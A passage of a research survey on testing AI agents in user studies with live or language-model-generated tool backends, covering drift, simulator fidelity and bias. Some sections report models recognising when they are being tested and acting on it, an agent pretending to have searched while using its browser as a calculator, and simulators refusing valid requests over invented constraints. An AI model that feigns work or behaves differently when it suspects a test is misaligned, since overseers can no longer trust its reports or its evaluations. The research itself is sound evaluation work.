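Drift biases a comparison when it is correlated with the design, which happens most simply when the designs are tested at different times. Suppose hotel prices rise as the date of the stay approaches, and this lowers satisfaction by 0.02 points a day. The study runs for 20 days, and the two designs are equally good. The table shows the chat window's false lead in satisfaction under different schedules.

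| Schedule | Average day, chat | Average day, cards | False lead for chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat for ten days, then cards for ten | 5.5 | 15.5 | 0.20 |
| Chat on odd days, cards on even days | 10 | 11 | 0.02 |
| Chat, cards, cards, chat, repeated | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Both designs every day | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The third schedule cancels a steady trend, but a sudden change could still affect one design more, for example if a three-day trade fair falls on two days of cards and one of chat. Running both designs every day deals with both problems. An even better schedule runs sessions in pairs, with one person on each design at the same hour, or has each person use both designs in one sitting, with half the participants starting on each. With 24 people, random assignment alone could easily put too many of the cards sessions into the last week.

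People who test agents on live services also keep their runs close together in time. *RMSWeb* ran all its models within the same period because scores drift as websites change. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends a short, continuous period because the same search on another day can return different extracts, in a different order, from different websites. These tests can finish in days because they have no participants to schedule. A user study may need weeks to recruit people, so pairing is more useful to it than speed.

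Drift can also affect one design more than another if their tasks differ. Kamiński and colleagues found that about 90% of effects stayed identical in one subject area, but only 19% to 25% did in others. If people use the chat window for a task with stable data and the cards for one with volatile data, drift will affect the cards more, even when both sessions take place in the same hour. Each design therefore needs the same mix of tasks.

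Pairing does not help when the designs lead the agent to send different requests and the service handles one kind badly. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial APIs with slightly wrong requests. One search for people with the rank "vp" returned 28,417 results, and the same search with "vice_president" returned none. The service reported success both times. When a rule for filling in a field appeared only in the written description, 44 of 61 tests failed silently like this, but all 111 tests produced a proper error message when software could check the rule.

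These rates come from a selected set of services, all reached through the platform of a company that employed the researchers, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is elsewhere. In further tests, agents that ran into a silent failure noticed it in 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that nothing existed. If a study participant typed "dog-friendly" into the chat window, while the cards offered a menu with the service's own term, "pets allowed", the cards would find hotels and the chat window would not. This is a real advantage of menus, but it would mislead a researcher who only wanted to compare ways of displaying results.

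### Recording and checking live replies

Researchers can find such cases by saving every request and raw reply, then checking whether the two groups received similar prices, equally long lists and equally many empty results. *When Search Agents Should Ask* also recommends publishing the raw replies so that others can replay them without recreating the web as it was in a particular week.

Replaying recordings during the study gives the tightest control. Kamiński and colleagues used this method to rank models because live results would depend on the day of the test. But recordings don't cover unforeseen requests, so using them in a user study would put the design that encourages unusual requests at a disadvantage.

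A compromise is to query the live service and store its replies for one day. If two paired participants make the same request, the second gets the first one's reply after the usual wait. New requests still go to the live service. Prices would still change from day to day, but this affects both designs equally if both are used every day.

Researchers can also measure directly how much a live service drifts. Li, Guo and colleagues sent each basic request twice to see how much the answer varied by itself, and one search returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042. A hotel study could begin every session with the same search, such as three nights in Barcelona on fixed dates, without showing it to the participant. The researchers could record its price and response time and account for any changes, such as higher prices during a trade fair or slower responses one afternoon, when they compare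 the ratings.

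## Tests that compare generated replies with real ones

Researchers can also test a generator against recordings of a live service by sending it a recorded request and comparing its reply with the real one. If they have no recordings, they can use coded tools whose correct answers they can compute, or have people or a language model judge the replies. None of the tests in this section had participants use an agent, so they measure the quality of generated data but not people's reactions to it.

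### Same request, same starting point

A fair test gives the generator the same request and the same prior state that the real service had. Suppose Hotel Arcs is real and a recording shows somebody booking its last room for three nights at €128. The generator then needs to know that one room was free at that price. Otherwise it may reply that the hotel is full, and the researchers can't tell whether it made a mistake or lacked the information. *MCP-Persona* reconstructed from each recording what the service must have stored beforehand and loaded that into its simulator.

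The researchers then compare the format, the values, any error messages and the state changes. The generator might write the price as text where the real service sends a number, or give a total of €374 instead of €384. If the booking fails, the generator might return a polite sentence instead of the service's error code. State changes are the hardest to check because the confirmation can be correct in every detail while the booked room is still listed as available. That mistake shows up only in the stored data or in a later search.

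Code can easily check whether two replies match exactly, but this is a strict test. For example, the real service creates a booking's number and timestamp when the request arrives, so a generator can't predict either. Some teams instead measure how similar the texts are, which can be too lenient because a confirmation for €128 and one for €182 are nearly identical as texts.

### Why a plausible reply is weaker evidence

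A team without real replies can use a second language model to check whether a generated reply fits the tool's documentation and the request. The second model can detect a check-out date that comes before the check-in date, but it can't detect a generated price of €128 for a room that really costs €182, because both prices fit the documentation.

The judge may also give higher scores to the generator whose replies are less like the real service's. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* compared general language models with a small model trained on real API replies. The table shows results for APIs that were not in the small model's training data. The judge scores replies from 1 to 10. Text overlap runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a generated reply shares with the real one.

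| Measure | o1-preview (general model) | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, successful calls | 7.67 | 6.86 |
| Text overlap, successful calls | 19.2 | 35.6 |
| Judge's score, failed calls | 1.81 | 8.28 |
| Text overlap, failed calls | 8.4 | 89.9 |

For successful calls, the judge preferred o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, although the small model's replies were closer to the real ones. For calls the real API had rejected, o1-preview did badly on both measures, probably because it often invented a successful reply. The other general models did little better. Even the trained model, with an overlap of 35.6, was far from reproducing the contents of successful replies, though the measure also penalises harmless differences in wording.

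Castellani and colleagues had no real service to compare with, because a language model had invented their tools. They counted a reply as correct if it agreed with the tool's description and the stored facts. They checked 200 replies by hand, including replies to faulty requests, and found 94% correct. For another 498 requests, the stored facts already contained the answer, so they checked the replies automatically and found 98% correct.

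They also compared their generator with 20 tools from ACEBench, an older test collection whose tools are ordinary code. Of 161 replies, 151 matched what the code returned. Most of the others differed because the generator and the code ran their checks in a different order. For example, if the user isn't logged in and the request details are also wrong, the error message depends on which is checked first.

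The judge model used by Castellani and colleagues gave the right verdict in 680 of 698 cases, and half of its 18 mistakes came from being too strict. This is much better than the results for *Gecko* above, where Zhang and colleagues used models to check requests rather than replies. The gap may be due to the models or to how subtle the errors were, since Castellani and colleagues tested their judge partly on deliberately mismatched requests and replies. They used the judge to cut their collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883. A researcher could use such a judge to remove contradictory hotel listings before a study, but it would keep an invented hotel with a sensible price.

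### Correct confirmations and wrong records

Language models can simulate services with accuracy of 94% or more, but they do much worse when they also have to say exactly what a call changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) defines simulation ability as how accurately a model predicts both the reply to an action and the resulting state, given the current state and the code that carries out the action.

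The true answers came from small synthetic services made of working code, such as a fund manager and a log of wildlife sightings. An agent called these services, and software recorded each reply and the stored data before and after the call. The test used 400 of these calls, from 167 services. The true answers are therefore exact, but none come from commercial services.

The test covered seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. Each model received the stored data, the tool call and the tool's code, and had to write the reply and list every change to the data. The state counted as correct only if all the changes were right. The table gives the range from the worst model to the best.

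| Changes to the stored data | Calls | Reply correct | State correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66–84% | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

The models predicted the correct state in between 32.5% (DeepSeek) and 42.3% (Qwen) of the 400 calls. Nearly all the errors came from calls that change something. Claude and MiniMax scored lowest on replies, often writing the right message but leaving out the structure around it. Ordinary code could add that structure, so this error matters less than the wrong states.

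Liu and colleagues call the drop in accuracy the state-change cliff. In a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, the models got 53% to 81% of states right with one change, 22% to 39% with two and 1% to 6% with five. Some decline is inevitable when every change has to be right. Gemini scored 81% with one change, so if all changes were equally hard and independent, it should have scored about 66% with two (0.81²) and 35% with five (0.81⁵). It scored only 39% and 5%, which suggests that calls with more changes also involve harder kinds of change.

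Calls with side effects are hard to simulate. For example, returning borrowed equipment updates four fields and adds a log entry, and every model got this call wrong. Among failures with three or more changes, models left out a required new entry in 68% to 79% of cases. A hotel booking is similar, because it may have to reduce the number of available rooms, charge a card, add a reservation and record a confirmation.

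Values that exist only once the code runs, such as the current time, are also hard to predict. When a call to check a one-time password required five changes, Qwen found all five but wrote a time that was 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as wrong. That error wouldn't matter in a user study, and ordinary code can supply the time anyway. But GPT-5.4 failed 202 of the 250 calls with three or more changes, and only 28% of those failures involved a value of this kind. Ignoring these values would raise its score from 19% to at most 42%, since the same answers may contain other errors.

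Models can easily make many changes at once if the changes all follow one pattern. Six of the models correctly blocked a property for ten consecutive days, which changes ten entries. In a hotel study, marking a room as taken for three nights may therefore be easier for a generator than updating the room, the payment and the customer's reservations together.

The models also rejected valid requests for false reasons. One call added three wildlife sightings. Three models rejected their latitudes as invalid, although latitudes such as 38.75 are normal, and DeepSeek rejected the sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. In another case, DeepSeek refused to complete a task on the grounds that it was already complete, although the data in its prompt showed it as in progress.

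Wrong states are harder to spot than refusals. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models still gave a correct reply at least half the time when they got the state wrong. A researcher who reads only the replies would miss these errors.

Turning on the models' reasoning mode helped little. On calls that change something, they got 19% to 25% of states right with it and 10% to 23% without it. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for the job. It beat all seven models on calls with up to four changes, but its accuracy also fell close to zero at five. Newer models may do better, but a researcher imitating a commercial service would face a harder task. The models in this test could read the service's code, and *MIRAGE* showed that a generator can be far less accurate without the code. They also received the current state directly, while in many designs the generator would have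 to work it out from a log. These difficulties favour the mixed design described earlier, in which code keeps track of rooms and prices.

### What the documentation leaves out

Researchers can usually read a service's documentation even when they can't see its code. *MCP-Persona* tested how well a simulator can imitate Lark, an office application with chat and calendars, from its documentation. It took 50 real calls to 14 Lark tools, 25 successful and 25 failed, and checked whether each simulator accepted and rejected the same calls as Lark.

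| Result | Built from documentation | Built from observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Faulty calls rejected | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| All calls treated correctly | 58% | 94% |

The simulator built from documentation did hardly better than one that accepted every call, which would have scored 50%. It rejected over half of the valid calls, which the testers attribute to invented constraints like those in the wildlife example. It also returned generic error messages instead of Lark's own codes.

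To build the better simulator, people first made valid calls to the real tools. A language model then produced faulty versions of these calls, such as ones with a missing field or two contradictory details, and the team recorded how the tools responded. The model-written programs described earlier were based on these records, so the result shows that observing a service helps, but not how well a language model does when it generates each reply live. The percentages are also rough because they come from only 50 calls to one application. The 94% could be lower for requests unlike the ones the team had collected.

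Li and colleagues checked their coded mocks of office services in more detail. They compared the mocks' replies with 169 recorded ones, including the names and types of all fields and the effects of each change. The table lists the 11 classes of bug they found, from most to least frequent.

| What the mock did | What the real service does |
|---|---|
| Returned the full record after a change | Returns only some of the fields |
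| Included an unused field and marked it as empty | Leaves the field out |
| Returned the same fields in every format | Varies the fields with the requested format |
| Represented an empty list in one way | Represents it in another |
| Included fields with default values | Leaves them out |
| Gave full details of every item in a list | Gives fewer details |
| Used the same fields for all types of item | Varies the fields with the type |
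| Lacked items that should always be there | Provides them in every account |
| Flattened nested data or left out inner fields | Keeps the full structure |
| Applied the wrong side effects after a change | Follows its own rules |
| Returned a fixed value | Calculates the value afresh |

Most of these bugs concern the format of a reply. They can confuse an agent or crash the software that reads the data, but a participant looking at a list of emails wouldn't notice an empty field that should have been left out of the data. Participants are more likely to notice bugs involving missing items, side effects and fixed values, such as a folder that still shows five unread messages after they have read one.

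The team also recorded 65 surprising behaviours, or quirks, in the real services: 16 for Google Docs, 15 for Slack, 13 for Calendar, 12 for Gmail and 9 for Drive. The count is a rough measure of what a developer would miss by relying on documentation, because developers differ in what surprises them. It has little to do with the size of the service. The real Google Docs API has only three methods but produced the most quirks, while the team implemented 41 methods for Drive and found the fewest. A researcher therefore can't assume that a simple hotel API will be easy to imitate.

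Li and colleagues fixed all 11 classes of bug before their tests and left two known differences in place. One of these differences, some extra fields in Calendar, didn't affect any score. They could fix the bugs in advance because a coded mock keeps behaving in the corrected way. A researcher can also add a quirk to a generator's instructions, but the generator may follow the instruction in one session and ignore it in the next, so the researcher needs to test it repeatedly.

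These checks covered structure and behaviour much more than content. A mock can return a calendar event that has all the right fields but describes an implausible meeting at 3 a.m. Researchers have to invent the content for Gmail or Slack anyway, but for hotels they would also need to check the prices.

### The same agents with real and generated tools

Errors in individual replies matter less if agents still succeed and fail at the same tasks. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* makes the most direct comparison. It ran three language models, each with two ways of planning, on 158 tasks, and tested each of these six agents with replies from the real APIs, from GPT-4o and from the small trained model described above.

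All the agents succeeded significantly less often with GPT-4o's replies than with the real APIs, but about as often with the trained model's replies. A generated backend can thus make agents look worse, but it can also hide their mistakes by answering bad requests.

The comparison excluded tasks in which a real API wasn't working, because the simulated APIs never fail. That makes sense for a test of fidelity, but it means the real APIs in the comparison were more reliable than those an agent would encounter in daily use. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones might imitate the real APIs more closely.

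Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared real and simulated sessions on a much larger scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To predict how often a new model would misbehave, they took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new one write the next response. For about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used a programming agent, GPT-5.4 generated the tools' replies.

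Another copy of GPT-5.4 then had to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the program files from that time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

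This is stronger evidence than a judgement of plausibility, because the judge could compare against a real session. But a generated reply can be impossible to tell from a real one and still contain different prices. The judge was also the same model as the simulator, and a person or a stronger model might spot differences it missed.

A hotel researcher could similarly help the generator by giving it recorded replies and letting it search the real site. If the real site is available, though, the agent could show the site's prices directly, and the generator would be needed only for actions the researcher doesn't want to carry out for real, such as booking and paying.

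The fully equipped simulator also preserved the agent's behaviour fairly well. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. But a mismatch between the test environment and the real one can hide most cases of a particular behaviour. In a separate forecast for ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the two environments, but suspect that the software used to produce the responses, which they have since corrected, mattered more than the simulated tools.

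We can't tell from either study whether two agents would rank the same with a generated hotel service as with the real one. The ranking stays the same if both lose about the same amount of accuracy, but an agent that relies more on exact error messages, for instance to correct its requests, may lose more than the other.

### Whether agents notice that the setting is artificial

An agent might also change its behaviour because it recognises that its surroundings are artificial. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell the two apart, in *EvalDetectBench*. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one.

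The models were asked directly, so the result doesn't show that they think about this during ordinary work or act on it. Their judgements also depended partly on style. In real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed, and all the judges found replies by Claude models the most natural. A backend could therefore seem artificial to these judges because of its wording, even if its facts are right.

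Williams and colleagues found that many tests are recognizable from the tasks themselves. GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When simulated sessions began with real users' messages, the rate was close to that for real conversations.

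This is fairly good news for user studies, because participants write to the agent in their own words. A request for a quiet hotel near the beach probably looks less like a test to an agent than a precisely worded exam question does. Instructions that a participant copies from a task sheet may look more like one. The false alarms in Williams and colleagues' study came largely from people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

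Evidence that agents act on such suspicions is weaker. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control simulated robots, including on dangerous tasks. Although the camera images did not look like photographs, the models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took unsafe actions in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other episodes.

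The model's suspicion that it was being tested may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have caused both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the instruction anyway. The researchers found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. Models can also recognise a test without writing it down, so their written reasoning doesn't show everything they notice.

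An agent in a hotel study might ask for more confirmations because generated replies look like a safety test, or it might book carelessly because nothing seems to be at stake. Researchers could test for both effects by giving the agent the same requests with recorded replies and with generated ones, then counting how often it asks for confirmation before booking. They wouldn't need participants for this.

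### What a person would notice

The errors that disrupt an agent differ from those a participant notices. An agent may fail because a field has the wrong name, but the participant never sees field names. The participant may notice that a "beachfront" hotel is in Gràcia, an inland district of Barcelona, while the agent passes the description on because it fits the request.

The tests above are therefore better evidence of whether an agent can work with generated data than of whether people will believe it. Most of them used invented services or private messages and appointments, which a participant couldn't check against the outside world. Only *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* compared the contents of replies from many public APIs, and it found low overlap for successful replies from APIs that the model had not seen. Even complete documentation of a hotel API wouldn't help a model much in matching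 real replies, because it explains how to request a price but doesn't contain tonight's prices.

The accuracy of single replies can also give too favourable an impression of a whole session. If 94% of replies are correct, as in the inspection by Castellani and colleagues, and errors are independent, only 40% of sessions with 15 calls (0.94¹⁵) would be free of errors. In a study with 24 participants, about 14 would get at least one wrong reply. At 98% accuracy, about 6 would. The real numbers could be lower, since Castellani and colleagues included many deliberately faulty requests, and participants won't notice every error. But a participant who knows the city may also object to replies that passed the inspection.

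Researchers could adapt OpenAI's comparison to find out. They could show pairs of hotel listings, one real and one generated, to people who know Barcelona and ask them to pick the real one without searching the web. If 20 people judged ten pairs each, the margin of error for the 200 answers would be about 7 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are related. If about 50% of the answers were correct, the generated listings would look real to people with local knowledge. Participants in the user study could still discover that a hotel was invented by searching the web.

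## How the generator can bias a comparison

Generated hotel listings could favour one of the two designs in a study even if people who know Barcelona couldn't tell them from real ones. The generator produces the hotels after it receives the agent's request, so it can make them fit that request. If two interfaces lead the agent to phrase its requests differently, users of one interface choose from a different set of hotels than users of the other.

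### One church, two cities

Suppose all participants want an inexpensive room near the Sagrada Família in Barcelona. Half use a chat window, where people type little, so the agent sends the service "cheap hotel". The other half use a form that asks for a price limit and a landmark, so the agent sends "under €120, within 1 km of the Sagrada Família".

Suppose a live service has forty hotels with free rooms. Eight cost less than €120, and two of those are within a kilometre of the church. The chat participants get all eight and have to find the two near the church on a map, while the form participants get only those two. Saving them some work is a real advantage of the form, but both groups are searching the same hotels, and what a participant asks for doesn't change where those hotels are.

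A generator has no fixed stock of hotels. In response to "cheap hotel", it might return eight cheap hotels scattered across the city, perhaps none of them near the church. In response to the form's request, it might return eight hotels that are all cheap and near the church, four times as many as the live service had. Participants using the form can then choose the one with the roof terrace. They will probably be more satisfied, partly because the generator invented hotels near the church when the form mentioned it.

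The researchers could separate the two causes by turning each set of invented hotels into a small fixed city and letting both interfaces search both cities. The table shows made-up satisfaction scores on a seven-point scale.

| | City invented for "cheap hotel" | City invented for the form's request |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Form | 4.9 | 5.6 |

The actual study measures only the chat window in its own city (4.6) and the form in its own city (5.6), so the form appears to be one point better. Within the same city, the form scores 0.3 or 0.5 points higher, 0.4 on average. With the same interface, the form's city scores 0.5 or 0.7 points higher, 0.6 on average. The interface therefore accounts for 0.4 of the one-point difference and the better-fitting data for 0.6. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the cities start to differ only after participants begin using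 their interfaces.

The bias can also favour the chat window. A generator that sees the participant's task as well as the request may answer "cheap hotel" with rooms near the church mentioned in the task. A live service would have answered such a vague request less well, so the comparison overstates how well the chat window works.

The number of hotels available can depend on the interface's page size. Lee and colleagues instruct their generator to return, in most cases, exactly as many items per page as the request specifies, and to return an empty list from the third page on unless earlier calls imply that there are more items. An interface that requests five hotels per page would therefore usually run out after ten, and one that requests twenty would run out after forty. On a live site, both could reach the same forty hotels.

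### Simulated people who change with the treatment

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, analysed the same problem in experiments where language models play the participants. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health-coaching agents. One agent discusses his training in technical terms, the other in general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may make the man a serious athlete when he talks to the first agent and a less active person when he talks to the second. If he is happier with the second agent, that agent may be better, or the model may have made him easier to please.

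In an experiment with real people, their traits exist before the treatment and stay the same whichever treatment they get. A language model receives a short description of a person, then the treatment, and infers the person's remaining traits from both. In the texts it learned from, certain people tend to get certain treatments. Athletes, for example, tend to have technical coaches, so the model is more likely to infer that a person is an athlete when the coach is technical.

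Lin and colleagues prove how this distorts the result. Here μ(a, b) is the average answer when the people inferred from treatment b receive treatment a. The simulated experiment measures μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0), which changes the treatment and the people together. The true effect keeps the people fixed, so it is the average of μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 1) and μ(1, 0) − μ(0, 0). Subtracting the true effect from the measured effect leaves what Lin and colleagues call selection bias, the average of μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0) and μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0), in which only the people change. The hotel table uses the same calculation, with cities in place of people.

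Researchers can't calculate the bias directly, because they don't see the traits that the model has inferred. Lin and colleagues look for signs of it with negative control outcomes, such as race, which depend on those traits but which the treatment could not change in a real person. If simulated users report a different mix of races after talking to a different agent, switching agents has changed the people being simulated.

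The team measured such differences with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. If 70% of the simulated users in one condition are citizens and 50% in the other, the distance is 0.5 × (0.20 + 0.20), or 0.20. Small samples produce a distance above zero even when the underlying proportions are the same.

The study tested six models in three settings. In a survey, simulated users read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then gave their own view. In the other two settings, they talked to an agent instructed to be positive or negative about a particular book or film. The initial descriptions of the simulated users contained only age and sex. Most models simulated 100 people, 30 times in each condition.

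The negative controls differed substantially between conditions across models and settings. The two smallest and oldest models showed very little difference in the film setting, which the team attributes to their weaker ability to infer context. If that is right, the problem would get worse as models improve. But one of these two models had by far the largest difference in the survey, so the evidence is mixed.

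Some of the controls are also less reliable than others. Real people who have just read an argument about border security might also answer the survey's questions about terrorism and climate change differently. No statement can change a person's race, so a shift in race is much stronger evidence.

To reduce the bias, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users more questions, picked one answer at random from both conditions, and added it to the description used in both. They then reran the experiment and repeated the process. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models. Adding religion and answers to questions about immigration reduced it. The measured effect of the treatment changed over the first few rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had distorted it. With one model, the adjustment made little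 difference in the conversations about books and films. Levelling off doesn't prove that the bias is gone, since the added questions may all miss the same trait.

### From invented people to invented hotels

Lin and colleagues did not test simulated services, so applying their result to hotels is an inference. The algebra is the same whether the model fills in a person's traits or a city's hotel rooms, but the size of the bias may be very different. A short tool call gives the model less information than a long conversation does. But because a hotel request is about hotels, it probably influences the hotels the model generates more directly than a remark about border security influences the race it assigns to a person.

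*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) examines a case closer to that of services. The researchers had a language model play a customer in a grocery shop and varied the price of one product. In real sales data, the prices of competing products are correlated, and a model trained on such data learns the correlation. When the researchers raised one price, the model could therefore respond as if competing products had become more expensive too, although they wanted everything else to stay constant. In the same way, a generator given the request "under €300" may generate prices for an expensive week and charge €210 for a room that it would have offered for €120 in reply to "cheap hotel".

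Negative controls can test whether the generator's data varies with the interface a participant uses. At the end of each session, the researchers could send the generator one more request that the participant never sees, such as a request for hotels near the airport and their breakfast arrangements. The participant's interface should not affect the answer. If breakfast is included much more often after form sessions than after chat sessions, the generator is producing different hotel data for the two interfaces.

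The test needs many more sessions than a user study provides. If half the hotels include breakfast and each session yields one answer, two groups of 12 sessions will differ by about 16 percentage points on average by chance alone. With 500 automated sessions per design, that average falls to about 2.5 points. The hidden request works only if the generator's prompt contains the earlier calls. Otherwise, the researchers have to compare unrequested details in the ordinary replies, such as how many hotels have a lift.

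### Changing the model behind the simulation

The choice of generator may also matter. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined this for simulated users on τ-bench, a test collection in which an agent handles customer service requests. A language model plays the customer, while the shop's data come from an ordinary database. The agent was always GPT-4o, and only the model playing the customer changed. Over all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the simulated customer can thus raise an agent's measured success rate by about 9 percentage points.

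The team then had about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer, each in four of 18 tasks. The agent had attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and the team had chosen three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks fairly close.

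Errors in opposite directions offset each other in the average. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans and never with the simulated customer. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. The first gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a task that fails five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth attempt. Chance doesn't explain the second gap in the same way, because it would tend to raise the success rate on those tasks towards the overall average of about 68%. But each of these groups had only three tasks, so one odd task could account for much of either gap.

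The simulation also matched results from some groups of people more closely than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between human and simulated results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

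The simulation's error may not cancel out in a comparison between designs, because its sign can change with the difficulty of the task and its size can vary between users. If a design makes a hard task moderately difficult, the simulation alone could make that design look better or worse than it is.

In the more recent *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.5 got similar scores whichever model played the user, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on two measures of success. The researchers also read 312 of the simulated user's answers and found only four that were wrong. A newer agent may depend less on how the user phrases things. But if the simulating models all share the same habits, the agent's scores can agree across them and still differ from its scores with people.

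Some of these habits are well documented. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's turns, and that 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The simulated customers also gave more specific information, which creates an "easy mode" for the agent. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulated customers stayed interested in cases where the real ones lost interest.

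### Services that always deliver

Generated services can also fulfil requests too readily, sometimes because their instructions require it. In *Gecko*, Zhang and colleagues instruct the generator to invent realistic data whenever a search asks for something missing from the stored state, and never to answer that nothing was found. Bookings and other changes must succeed unless they contradict an earlier reply. That makes sense for *Gecko*, which lets an agent rehearse a task before doing it with real tools. In a hotel study, every search would return results, and every hotel would have rooms unless an earlier reply had said it was full.

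*FABRIC* (2025), by contrast, uses a prompt that tells the generator to return an error such as "Service unavailable" occasionally, even if the call is valid. The failure rate then depends on how the model interprets "occasionally". If 5% of calls fail, and each search takes one call in the chat window but four in the form, about 5% of chat searches and 19% of form searches (1 − 0.95⁴) would hit an error. Neither design would have these errors under *Gecko*'s rules. One line in the prompt could therefore decide which design people prefer, and a description of the study would probably omit it.

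Generators can also reject requests that the real service would accept, as Liu and colleagues found with the wildlife sightings. Telling the model to be strict may therefore add the failures it had left out but also introduce ones that the real service would not produce.

Generated search results have a similar problem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained a language model to simulate seven kinds of environment, had to instruct the simulated search engine to "tease information without fully answering". Training with this engine raised the number of pages agents opened per task from 2.5 to 4.0, whereas training with a live search engine lowered it to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information. In a user study, an agent that receives incomplete results may well open more pages too, even though it isn't being trained, and the participant would have to wait for each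 one.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) trains its generator to produce either useful or useless documents, depending on a few words in the prompt. Researchers can use this to plant bad results on purpose, but the same sensitivity means that other small differences in wording, including those that come from the interface, might also change the quality of the data.

### The same few hotels

Generated data may also be less varied than real data. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents on generated documents, warns that these may be cleaner, less noisy and less diverse than real search results, but it does not measure the difference. A real list of hotels may include one with a blurry photo, one with no reviews and one that lists its distance from the wrong station. If the generator leaves out such entries, a comparison could understate the benefit of interfaces that help people cope with incomplete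 or contradictory information.

Firmer evidence comes from simulated participants. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had GPT models repeat twelve commercial design tests in which 3,431 people had shown where they would click on a screen. The simulated clicks were distributed significantly differently from the real ones in 53% of tasks. In preliminary tests, three runs with the same settings gave almost the same results for all twelve studies, and varying the randomness settings in the main tests did not make the clicks meaningfully more like people's. If hotel data behave similarly, getting similar lists from repeated runs shows only that the model is consistent.

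Generated data could also lack variety by overrepresenting certain brands, districts or price levels. None of these studies measured this in generated hotel data, so it is unclear how strong the skew is. Such a skew is plausible because language models tend to write what was common in their training texts, and popular districts appear in more texts than quiet ones. It would bias a comparison if it helped one interface more than another. For example, if all the hotels are in the old town, a map looks cluttered but a plain list looks the same. Researchers could check for this by generating a few hundred lists and counting the names, districts and prices before they invite participants.

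### One model as agent, backend and judge

A laboratory with access to one good model tends to use it for everything, so a study can easily have the same model in several roles. That model then generates both the agent's guesses and the backend's data.

In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) had agents play a text game about household chores, without human participants. Before each choice, the agent's own model described the outcome of each candidate action and then rated the actions. When the researchers supplied the true outcomes instead, the three models chose correctly 8 to 11 percentage points more often than with no description. The models' own descriptions changed accuracy by between −1.2 and 0.1 points compared with no description. The smallest model described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked, and the other two did so for about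 a quarter.

Over whole games, one of the larger models did benefit from its own descriptions, which reminded it of what it had already seen and believed. Its success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3%, although two thirds of the objects it imagined and went to look for weren't there. A wrong guess did limited damage in the game, because the agent opened the cupboard and found it empty. With a generated backend that runs on the same model, the cup might well be in the cupboard, because the backend would make the same guess.

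A hotel agent might assume that a beach hotel has a pool and book it without checking. With a real service, that assumption would sometimes be wrong. But if the generator tends to give beach hotels pools, the assumption would usually be right, and the agent would look capable to the participant. This could bias a comparison between an agent that guesses and one that asks questions before it books, because the guesses would be right more often than with a real service.

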